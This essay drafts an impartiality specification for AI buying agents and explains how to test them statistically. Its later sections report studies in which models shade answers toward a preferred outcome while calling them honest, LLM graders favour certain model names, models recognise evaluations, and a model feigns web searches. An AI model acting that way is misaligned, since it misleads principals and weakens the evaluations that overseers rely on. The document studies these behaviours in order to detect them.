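| 1 | **Scope.** The agent follows these clauses when it chooses between counterparties, negotiates with them or divides supply among them. It serves its principal and does not represent the counterparties. | UK Procurement Act, section 12 | The Act binds public buyers. The draft also covers private principals, who can override much of it. |
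| 2 | **Comparator.** Counterparties are comparable if they seek the same contract, or trade the same goods with the principal at about the same time. The agent compares them point by point. Size, fame and age do not make them incomparable. | The eye-drop case; *Office Design Group* | In the eye-drop case, a wholesaler too far from any Costco recovered nothing. The draft does not require the two firms to compete. |
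| 3 | **Equal process.** Comparable counterparties get the same information, questions, deadlines and chances to revise. | UK Procurement Act, section 12(2) | The agent may leave firms with no realistic chance out of later rounds. |
| 4 | **Permitted reasons.** Different treatment needs a justification: a criterion the principal set before offers arrived, a difference in cost, quality, delivery or risk, or a rival's genuine offer. The difference in treatment must not exceed what the justification supports. | Robinson-Patman Act defences | The Act covers sellers' prices. The draft also covers buyers, and treatment other than price. |
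| 5 | **Excluded reasons.** The agent ignores list position, speed of reply (unless the principal needs speed), names that stand in for facts it could check, unsupported claims, flattery, pleading, and benefits to the model's developer or the software's vendor. | Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | The Act stops the largest platforms from favouring their own services. The draft covers every agent and includes accidental biases. |
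| 6 | **Ties and shortages.** If the best offers are too close to separate, the agent asks its principal or draws lots. If it can divide the supply, it uses one formula, fixed in advance. | Stevens's dissent in *Engquist*; *Terry v. Atlantic Richfield* | Stevens accepted a coin toss. The draft requires a draw that someone can check. |
| 7 | **Materiality threshold.** The agent corrects any unequal process it finds. It reports to its principal any unexplained gap in terms above 2%, and any smaller gap that keeps favouring the same firm over twelve months. | Southern Glazer's settlement | The settlement would require compensation above its thresholds. The draft requires a report and leaves the remedy to the principal. |
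| 8 | **Record.** The agent records the criteria and their weights before it opens the offers, and each justification when it acts on it. | *Roth Steel* | The court found no evidence that Sharon had relied on its stated reason at the time. The draft makes the agent keep such evidence. |
| 9 | **Partial instructions.** The agent follows its principal's explicit, lawful instruction to favour or avoid a counterparty, without asking why. It does not extend the preference beyond the instruction or lie about it. | *Colgate* | Colgate announced its conditions. The principal may keep its preference private. |
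| 10 | **Unlawful instructions.** The agent refuses an instruction that it has good reason to believe is unlawful, tells its principal why, and does whatever it lawfully can of the rest. | Robinson-Patman Act, section 2(f); *Automatic Canteen* | The Act makes buyers liable for what they knew. The draft makes the agent stop before the deal. |

Like the Robinson-Patman Act, clause 2 leaves size out of the definition of a comparator, so that the agent has to justify any reliance on size. Under clause 4, the agent can still prefer a large carton maker to a small one, for example because the small one could not fill an order of 20,000 cartons.

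When the agent bargains, clause 4 applies to how it responds to offers and reasons, not to the price it pays. It can therefore comply even if it pays Dunmore 91 cents and Hale 84. Clause 7 then requires it to tell the furniture maker about the 7-cent gap. The furniture maker may be pleased, or it may worry that Hale will go out of business or learn that Dunmore is paid more.

The 2% threshold is a guess. For cartons at 92 cents, it is a little under 2 cents, which allows for ordinary haggling but would still catch the gap between Dunmore and Hale. It would be far too high in a trade where sellers make a 1% profit, so the principal should be able to change it. The part of the clause about repeated gaps matters more when an agent makes thousands of purchases, since a steady bias of half a cent can shift a lot of business without crossing the threshold.

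Clauses 2 to 7 are defaults, but how easily the principal can override them also matters. In OpenAI's system, hints in the context can override guidelines, while only an explicit instruction can override stronger defaults. Even-handedness should be one of the stronger defaults. Otherwise, an agent that read the furniture maker's friendly emails to Hale might conclude that it should favour Hale. OpenAI gives the same reason for protecting truthfulness and objectivity, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Newsroom America reports that under the revised Model Spec, users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it.

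The principal cannot waive the ban on lying in clause 9 or any part of clause 10, because these are not defaults. Clause 10 does not make the agent an informant. OpenAI tells its models not to act as enforcers of the law or whistleblowers, and a buying agent that reported its principal to the authorities over a pricing question would often be wrong about the law. The agent usually needs only to refuse and explain why, because the principal can then ask a lawyer.

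The software vendor in the commission example is not the principal, so its instruction to favour carton makers that pay the commission has no force under clause 9. Clause 5 also excludes the commission as a reason to favour them. If the furniture maker knows about the commission and accepts it, perhaps because the software costs less as a result, the furniture maker can give the instruction itself.

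### "Prefer our current supplier"

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The draft specification should include some harder examples.

Suppose the furniture maker tells its agent to prefer its current supplier, Hale. A private company may do this, so the agent should not ask why, but it needs to ask how strong the preference is. If the furniture maker would accept a price up to 2% above the best rival's, Hale keeps the order, because its bid of 92 cents is about 1.1% above Dunmore's 91. If the furniture maker doesn't answer, the agent should assume the weakest preference, one that only breaks ties, and state that assumption when it reports the result.

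The preference applies to the choice of supplier, not to the process. Hale gets the same deadline as Dunmore and Ostrow, and no private hint about their prices. The furniture maker could override this too, but the word "prefer" does not clearly do so.

The case is harder if the furniture maker has already decided to stay with Hale and wants the other bids only to push Hale's price down. Dunmore and Ostrow might each spend two days on a bid that cannot win. The draft doesn't require a private buyer to hold a genuine competition, but it forbids the agent to pretend to hold one. The agent could instead ask Dunmore for a list price for comparison, which might take Dunmore ten minutes. This gives the furniture maker a weaker threat to use against Hale, and the draft accepts that disadvantage to the principal for the sake of honesty.

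### "Prefer local firms"

The word "local" could refer to a firm's head office, its factory or its workers. Ostrow might have its factory in the same town as the furniture maker but belong to a foreign company, while Dunmore has its head office in the town and its factory 200 miles away. The agent should ask why the furniture maker prefers a local firm. If it wants quicker deliveries, the agent can compare delivery times, and a distant firm with a warehouse nearby may do as well as a local one. If it wants to support jobs in the town, the factory's location matters more.

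A town council could not give this instruction as freely. In his letter on the UK procurement bill, Lord True rejected local employment as a reason for treating bidders differently. The council's agent should therefore decline to favour local bidders for that reason alone, and suggest that the council use an announced criterion, such as apprenticeships, instead.

A private buyer might also use "local" to disguise an unlawful preference. If the furniture maker adds that it doesn't want to deal with the immigrant families who own the firms across the river, the agent has good reason to believe that the instruction discriminates by race or national origin, and should refuse it. If the furniture maker writes only "local", the agent has no such evidence, and refusing every geographic preference on suspicion would block many innocent ones. The agent would do better to record which firms the preference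 excluded, so that someone can later check whether the preference was really about location.

### "Never tell bidder B what you told bidder A"

This instruction may be proper. If Dunmore has sent the agent its prices and a drawing of a new carton design, the agent should not pass them on to Ostrow. The revised Model Spec requires similar discretion in personal matters. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes an example where a woman asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants, and ChatGPT should not mention the pregnancy she confided in another conversation. If the agent protects Dunmore's confidences, it should protect Ostrow's as well.

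But the agent may also have told Dunmore details of the order, such as that the price must include pallets or that demand doubles in November. Keeping these from Ostrow gives Dunmore an advantage. Taken literally, the instruction would even stop the agent from telling Ostrow the deadline, which the furniture maker almost certainly doesn't intend. The agent should ask whether it may share facts about the order while keeping each bidder's own information private. Most principals would probably agree, because firms make better bids when they know what they are bidding for.

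If the furniture maker insists that only Dunmore should know about November, clause 9 lets the agent comply. Ostrow then gets worse treatment for a reason the agent may never learn. This is the least attractive result of the draft, but it follows from private buyers' freedom to choose their suppliers. A human purchasing manager given the same orders would also comply.

The agent still may not lie, so if Ostrow asks whether all the bidders have the same information, the agent cannot say yes. It can decline to discuss the other bidders, but Ostrow may infer the answer if the agent refuses only when the answer is no. To avoid this, the agent would have to give the same refusal in every tender, including the fair ones. The ban on lying also stops the agent from using the secrecy to tell Dunmore and Ostrow that each is the highest bidder and must cut its price.

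For a public buyer, this version of the instruction would breach section 12(2) of the UK Procurement Act, unless a difference between the bidders justified it. The agent should refuse it under clause 10.

### A handicap for the stronger bidder

Economists would object that impartiality can cost the principal money even when the agent makes no mistakes. In *Optimal Auction Design* (1981), Roger Myerson showed that a seller can earn more by favouring the weaker bidder.

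Suppose a seller has one item and two possible buyers. The first buyer's value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the second's anywhere from 0 to 2. The seller knows these ranges but not the actual values. Myerson proved that the seller earns the most on average by ranking buyers on their "virtual value" instead of their value v:

virtual value = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

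Here F(v) is the probability that the buyer's value is below v, and f(v) is the probability density at v. The amount subtracted reflects the profit the seller has to leave buyers with higher values, who could otherwise pretend to value the item less.

For the first buyer, F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so the virtual value is 2v₁ − 1. For the second, F(v) = v/2 and f(v) = 1/2, so it is 2v₂ − 2. The second buyer should win only if 2v₂ − 2 is greater than 2v₁ − 1, so v₂ must exceed v₁ by more than 0.5. The seller should also refuse to sell to anyone whose virtual value is negative, which sets a minimum price of 0.5 for the first buyer and 1 for the second.

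The same logic applies to a buyer, with costs in place of values. If Dunmore's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 90 cents a carton, and Ostrow's anywhere from 84 to 94, the furniture maker should choose Dunmore only if its cost is more than 2 cents below Ostrow's. Dunmore would then lose some orders that it could fill more cheaply than Ostrow, but the threat of losing them keeps its price down. Clause 4 does not let the agent do this on its own initiative, since a firm's efficiency is not a reason to treat it worse.

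One reply is that the principal has other ways to get a better price. The averages below come from applying Myerson's formula to his two buyers, when the winner pays the lowest amount that would still have won.

| How the seller treats the buyers | Average revenue |
|---|---|
| Equally, with no minimum price | 0.417 |
| With the 0.5 handicap, but no minimum price | 0.542 |
| Equally, with the same minimum price of 0.75 for both | 0.557 |
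| Equally, with no minimum price, but with a third buyer like the first | 0.583 |
| With the handicap and separate minimum prices | 0.646 |

Setting a single minimum price for both buyers or inviting one more weak buyer each earns slightly more than the handicap alone. An agent can do both without treating anyone unequally, and contacting another carton maker takes almost no effort. These alternatives earn less than the full scheme, which earns 16% more than equal treatment with the best common minimum price.

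The handicap also depends on knowing each firm's range. If the seller is wrong and the second buyer's value lies between 0 and 1, like the first's, a minimum price of 1 shuts that buyer out. The seller then earns 0.25 on average, compared with 0.333 from treating the two equally with no minimum price. A buying agent would often have to guess a carton maker's costs from its name, size or website, and the experiments on brands and sources give little reason to trust such guesses. Over several years, a handicap would also discourage Dunmore from buying better machines, since lowering its costs would increase its handicap.

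A principal that knows its market well can still choose a handicap. Clause 4 permits this because the handicap would be a criterion set before the offers arrive. The principal would normally have to announce it, because in an ordinary tender, where the winner gets the price it bid, a handicap works by making the stronger firm bid lower. Dunmore will bid lower only if it knows that matching Ostrow's bid is not enough to win.

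### One rule for everyone, with unequal results

The second objection is that the draft is too easy to evade. In *Discrimination via Symmetric Auctions* (2017), Deb and Pai studied auctions in which the seller must apply the same rules to every bidder, so that swapping two bidders' bids swaps their results. They found that this requirement barely limits the seller's ability to discriminate.

Their result relies on strong bidders usually facing weaker rivals, while weak bidders usually face a stronger one. So if what a firm pays or receives depends on its rivals' bids, the same formula can have different average effects on strong and weak bidders.

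Suppose the furniture maker announces that it will pay the winner 2 cents a carton less than its bid if all the other bids are above 92 cents. The rule names no bidder, but Dunmore often loses the 2 cents because it has lower costs than its rivals, whose bids are often above 92 cents. Ostrow rarely loses them, because it competes against Dunmore's low bids. A swap test on the names would not detect this difference, because the agent would treat Ostrow the same way if Ostrow were in Dunmore's position.

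Part of the answer is to apply clause 4 to the agent's rules as well as its individual decisions. If the agent invented the 2-cent deduction, the agent would have to justify it, but the deduction has nothing to do with the cost, quality, delivery or risk of the cartons. The Supreme Court similarly looked beyond a rule's uniformity when it condemned Morton Salt's quantity discounts.

A simpler safeguard is to limit the kinds of rules an agent may write. If the agent pays the winner what it bid and never makes a firm's terms depend on its rivals' bids, it loses the main tool that Deb and Pai describe. This limit would also exclude some useful auctions, such as those in which the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid. The principal could allow one of these standard formats by announcing it before the bids arrive. The method in Deb and Pai's proof requires a seller that knows the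 bidders' likely values and bidders that can work out their best response to an unusual formula. Few carton makers can work out such a response today, although their agents may soon be able to.

None of this helps if the principal chooses a rule because of whom it will hurt. A private principal may do so under clause 9 if the rule is lawful, just as it may refuse to buy from Dunmore at all. An agent that understands that the 2-cent deduction will fall mostly on Dunmore should tell the principal, which may have copied the rule without realising this.

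## Testing whether an agent meets the specification

Computer scientists have a formal version of "treat like cases alike", which they call individual fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* for decisions about people, such as loans, but it applies equally well to bids:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two cases, and d(x, y) measures how different they are for the purpose of the decision, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1. M(x) is the set of probabilities that the decision-maker assigns to the possible outcomes for x, and D is the distance between two such sets. So the two decisions may not differ by more than the two cases do.

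A common choice for D is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Suppose an agent accepts a bid 60% of the time when it carries Dunmore's name and 45% of the time when it carries Hale's. Acceptance and rejection each differ by 15 percentage points, so D is 0.15. If the name is irrelevant, d is 0, so the agent has broken the rule.

Choosing d, the measure of how different two businesses are, raises the comparator problem again. As Westen's argument implies, the inequality has no content until someone decides which differences count. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the measure "one of the most challenging aspects" of their approach. They suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision.

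For a tender, it makes sense to set d at 0 when two bids differ only in something clause 5 excludes, such as the name, and at 1 when they differ on a criterion the principal has set. Clause 4 covers whether the agent gave that criterion too much weight. d cannot simply follow the price gap, because an agent that always buys the cheapest suitable cartons accepts a bid of 91 cents and rejects one of 92, so D is 1. If d were 0.01 because the prices differ by about 1%, the agent would have to choose almost at random between them.

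An agent could also satisfy the inequality by drawing lots for every contract. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by choosing, among all the rules that satisfy it, the one that gives the decision-maker the smallest loss. A tester likewise has to check that the agent still buys good cartons cheaply.

### Which clauses suit which test

Clauses 1 and 2 of the draft only determine when the others apply. The rest call for different kinds of evidence.

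| Evidence | Clauses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swap test | 5, and the limits on a preference in 9 | Exchange the names on two bids, their order, or which one uses the model developer's services, and see whether the winner changes. |
| Logs | 3, 6, 7 and 8, and lies about rival bids under 9 | Check that every bidder had the same deadline and that the agent recorded its criteria before it opened the bids. |
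| Judgment | 4 and 10 | Decide whether a better delivery record justified paying an extra 2 cents a carton. |

Auditing the logs for breaches of clause 3 requires few statistics. If the agent told Dunmore on Tuesday that demand doubles in November and never told Ostrow, it breached the clause, and a program can search every tender for similar breaches. The program should compare bids on the same point, as the Federal Circuit did in *Office Design Group*. If only Hale's bid was unclear about pallets, the agent may question Hale alone.

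Testers can also check how often an agent asks for more information. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that screen job applicants, loans and patients, measured this rate for cases that were identical except for the person's name. A buying agent's logs would similarly show if it regularly demands references from unknown firms but not from famous ones. The logs should come from the software that sends the messages, because an agent's own summary may leave things out.

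### Two equal bids, 400 times

Suppose a tester writes pairs of equal carton bids and has the agent make 400 independent decisions. Each bid carries Dunmore's name half the time and Hale's the other half, and each name comes first equally often. An agent that ignores names should choose Dunmore about 200 times. The tested agent chooses Dunmore 230 times, or 57.5% of the time.

If the agent had no preference, the standard error of that share, which measures how far it typically strays from 50% by chance, would be:

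√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

The result is 7.5 percentage points from half, or three standard errors. An impartial agent would produce a result at least this far from half, in either direction, in only about 3 of 1,000 tests, so the tester can conclude that the name affects the choice. The true share is probably between about 53% and 62%. The same bid wins 57.5% of the time under one name and 42.5% under the other, so D in the inequality is 0.15 when it should be 0.

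Smaller preferences need larger tests. Suppose the true share is 55%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of decisions required is:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With only 400 decisions, the tester would miss a true 55% share almost half the time. Detecting a true share of 51% would take about 19,600 decisions.

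These figures assume that the decisions are independent. If the tester wrote only 40 pairs of bids and ran each ten times, the ten results for one pair would tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the 400 decisions would be equivalent to about 108 independent ones. The standard error would rise to 4.8 points, and a share of 57.5% would no longer be convincing. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered results. Mistakes of this kind are common. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Rewording a question doesn't make the results independent, so Kaplan treats six paraphrases of one question as a single unit.

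### More than two names

A tester who compares the gap between the highest and lowest of three carton makers' scores with the gap between two identical runs of the agent will overestimate the bias, because the range of three random numbers is on average 1.5 times the difference between two. For six names the factor is about 2.25. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft, where they took a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial bias.

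Their remedy is to shuffle the names within each set of otherwise identical cases thousands of times and count how often the names' average scores differ as much as they did before shuffling. If they rarely do, the names affect the scores. This test requires no assumption about how the agent's scores vary.

Testing many features creates another problem. A tester who checks 20 irrelevant features separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm from a perfectly impartial agent. There are two standard corrections:

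- **Holm's method** compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first failure. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no bias.) It keeps the risk of even one false alarm below 5%.
- **The Benjamini-Hochberg method** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the second with 2 × 0.05/20, and so on. It flags every result up to the last one that passes, and keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%.

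The preference for Dunmore has a p-value of about 0.003. If that were the smallest of the 20 p-values, it would narrowly miss Holm's threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025. It would still be significant under Benjamini-Hochberg if a larger p-value met its own threshold. A second-smallest p-value of 0.004 would be enough, since the threshold for that rank is 2 × 0.05/20, or 0.005. Benjamini-Hochberg seems better for deciding what to investigate, and Holm's method for deciding whether to withdraw an agent.

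Either way, the tester has to count every comparison, including the uninteresting ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects across all the comparisons it runs. The tester should also decide beforehand which results to group together for the correction. Morla and colleagues changed their grouping after seeing that their original plan counted some evidence twice. Four results remained significant after correction under the new grouping, compared with six under the old one.

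### How large a preference matters

With a million decisions, a share of 50.2% would be four standard errors from half. Few people would withdraw an agent over so small a difference, so the tester also needs a threshold for how large a difference matters. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) includes one by adding a small constant, τ, to the distance in the inequality.

A threshold in money is easier for a principal to understand, and *A Cue's Hidden Price* describes how to find one. The tester gradually raises the price of the favoured product until the agent chooses it only half the time, and the extra price at that point measures the effect of the irrelevant feature. In the paper's tests, each of six kinds of sales message led agents to choose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the extra price at the halfway point ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.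 It was higher for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than for "Only a few left in stock", even though agents chose products with the first message less often at equal prices.

Suppose Dunmore and Hale win equally often when Hale bids 92 cents and Dunmore 92.9. Dunmore's name then offsets a price about 1% higher, or $180 a month on 20,000 cartons. The furniture maker can compare that 1% with the 2% threshold in clause 7. The tester should also report how often the first bid wins, because an agent that always picks it would seem to favor neither name.

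Finding no bias in a small test proves little. Kaplan addresses this by setting the acceptable range in advance and passing a model only if the whole margin of error falls inside it. If the agent is truly impartial, a test needs about 860 decisions to have an 80% chance of showing that Dunmore's share is within 5 percentage points of half, and about 5,350 to have the same chance of showing that it is within 2.

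The right range depends on how many buyers use the same model. If 200 furniture makers' agents all face tied bids from Dunmore and Hale, and they choose Dunmore 57.5% of the time, Dunmore gets 115 contracts and Hale gets 85. At 52%, the split is 104 to 96. A range of 2 points therefore seems reasonable for the developer of a widely used model, while a single furniture maker could accept 5.

### Explaining a price gap

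Swap tests use bids that a tester has made equal, but real deals differ in many ways at once. Suppose Hale's selling agent charges independent shops an average of 88 cents a carton and chains 80. A regression can estimate how much of the 8-cent gap legitimate differences explain:

price = a + b·independent + c·delivery cost + e·volume + month + error

The variable "independent" is 1 for an independent shop and 0 for a chain, and "month" allows for changes in the price of cardboard. The regression finds the values that best fit all the sales. If delivering to independents costs 5 cents more per carton and nothing else differs, b falls from 8 cents to 3, and the agent has to explain the remaining 3 cents.

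Leaving out a relevant factor makes the agent look worse than it is. A regression that omitted delivery costs would attribute all 8 cents to the agent. Ferguson objected to the paired sales in the Southern Glazer's case for this reason.

Controlling for the wrong factor can make an agent look more impartial than it is. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with Duke Power, which promoted only employees who had a high school diploma. The requirement excluded most black employees, and the Supreme Court found that it had little to do with the work. A regression that controlled for education would have shown a smaller racial gap, because it would have treated the requirement as legitimate.

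A buying agent could produce the same effect by rating suppliers. Suppose it rates well-known firms about 9 out of 10 for reliability and unknown ones about 6, based only on their names, and pays an extra cent a carton for each point. Well-known firms then get 3 cents more a carton. In a regression that includes the rating, all 3 cents will appear to come from reliability and none from fame. The tester should therefore control only for facts that the agent did not produce itself and clause 4 would accept as reasons.

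Order volume is a borderline control variable. Under the Robinson-Patman Act, a large order justifies a lower price only to the extent that it saves the seller money. If the regression already includes delivery and production costs, adding volume may make a discount look justified when no saving supports it. It is worth running the regression both with and without volume, and investigating any price gap that appears only when volume is left out.

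Jung and colleagues propose a more systematic remedy. The tester uses all the available information to estimate each supplier's chance of the outcome that matters, such as on-time delivery, and then compares how the agent treats suppliers with the same estimated chance. The last step is to check how much a factor missing from the data could change the result. When the researchers applied this method to 2.2 million police stops in New York, their estimates of racial disparities in searches for weapons were larger than those from an ordinary regression.

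The furniture maker has delivery records only for suppliers it has bought from. Small trial orders with new suppliers would help fill this gap.

Jung and colleagues show that comparing how the chosen suppliers perform can be a misleading test of whether an agent held them to the same standard. If the unknown firms that win contracts deliver on time more often than the famous ones, the agent may have held the unknown firms to a higher standard, but the same result can occur when the standard is equal. Suppose the agent accepts any firm with at least a 90% chance of delivering on time. If the famous firms that qualify have a 95% chance and the unknown ones 99%, the unknown winners will perform better.

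### Reasons that were not the cause

Clause 8 requires the agent to record its reasons, but the recorded reasons may not be the real ones. In one experiment in *Value Leakage*, a user asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and a bad cause would if it fell on the other. For the most biased models, about 90% of estimates landed on the side that helped the good cause.

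In one run, the good cause would receive the donation only if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest. Nobody could detect this bias from the answer alone, because 36 million is plausible. It appears only when someone compares many answers given under this donation rule with many given under the reverse rule.

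A tester can do the same with an agent's recorded reasons by treating each one as a prediction. If the agent writes that Ostrow won because of its seven-day delivery, the tester changes the seven days to twelve and reruns the tender. If Ostrow wins just as often, faster delivery was not the deciding reason, unless the agent had another reason that was sufficient alone. The record is still useful because it gives the tester something specific to check.

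### Graders with favourites

A swap test needs no grader because the result is simply which business the agent chose. But someone has to judge whether the agent's reasons were adequate under clause 4, and companies are unlikely to pay people to read thousands of decisions. The obvious alternative is to use another AI model, but it may also be biased towards certain businesses.

*Value Leakage* also tested coding agents as graders. The agents scored answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Every agent gave higher scores to answers labelled with the names of more capable models. Anthropic's Claude Code also scored answers labelled Claude Opus 3 above those labelled GPT-4o, while OpenAI's Codex scored the GPT-4o-labelled answers higher on one of two sets of answers. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

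The first precaution is to hide the names of the suppliers and of the model behind the agent from the grader. A different model can then check the grader's verdicts. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), this check raised accuracy on questions designed to trigger a grader's biases from 80.5% to 88.4% when the researchers chose the checker to suit the type of bias, but only to 82.4% when they used the same checker for everything. Even the best arrangement was wrong about one time in nine, so people should still review a random sample and any decision that could make a supplier lose its business.

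Graders are more dependable for comparing an agent before and after an update. Kaplan points out that a grader's errors cancel if they are the same both times. A grader that is always too lenient about vague reasons can still show that the agent has started giving more of them. It will miss a change only if the change consists entirely of behavior the grader cannot detect.

### Agents that recognise a test

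An agent might also treat suppliers more evenly when it suspects someone is checking. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model from each of three major developers did better than its predecessors.

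A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether recognition has an effect. Other evidence is mixed. In *Value Leakage*, telling models they were being evaluated reduced their bias on average. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned being tested still behaved much the same.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so looking for such mentions is not enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from real ones.

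A swap test offers some protection because the agent sees each version of a tender separately and so cannot make its answers match. But it could still ignore famous names whenever a tender looks artificial. Morla and colleagues cite a finding that instructions against bias reduced disparities in hiring tests with little detail but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. Similarly, an agent may pass a test that uses a tender for "Product X" from "Supplier A" and still be biased when tenders are realistic.

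The best available way to make tests hard for an agent to recognize is to build them from real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It labeled the replayed conversations as tests about as often as the real ones.

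### From the laboratory to real tenders

Replaying real work also predicts behaviour after release better than difficult test questions do. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of misbehaviour that changed in frequency by at least a factor of 1.5 with a new model. Where they could compare the two methods, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for difficult test questions.

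Replay testing can still badly misestimate how often a behavior occurs. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched for something, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product.

The furniture maker has the records to replay last year's tenders with the suppliers' names swapped, but Hale and most outside auditors do not. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use conversations that people had agreed to publish. Their predictions were typically within about a factor of three of the real rates, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents than for the rest.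 An outside auditor of buying agents will therefore probably need access to real tenders, under a duty of confidentiality.

Replay is hardest when the agent does something new, such as asking Hale a question that nobody asked last year, because the records contain no answer. Williams and colleagues faced the same problem with coding agents and had another model simulate the missing tool responses. When the simulating model had access to the original files and conversation, a model judging which version was real picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Nobody has yet shown that this works for simulating a supplier in a negotiation.

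The tester should also use the settings the buyer will use. Kaplan trained a small model on increasing shares of harmful medical advice and then tested it on unrelated questions. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers seemed normal until the harmful share reached 90%. Without reasoning, its answers got steadily worse as the share rose. A software vendor that turns off reasoning to save money should therefore repeat the tests. Anyone whose model has changed should also repeat them, because an update reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's position bias.

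A platform can measure some biases during real purchases. If it gives each buyer's agent the bids in a separate random order, it can use its logs to test whether a bid's position affects its chance of winning. Over 3,000 tenders with three bids each, the first bid should win about a third of the time if position has no effect, with a standard error of 0.9 points. A share of 36% would be strong evidence of bias, even though the bids were not equal, because each had the same chance of coming first. The platform could also test for bias towards supplier names by hiding them in a random half of the tenders, as long as the agent still received each supplier's delivery record.
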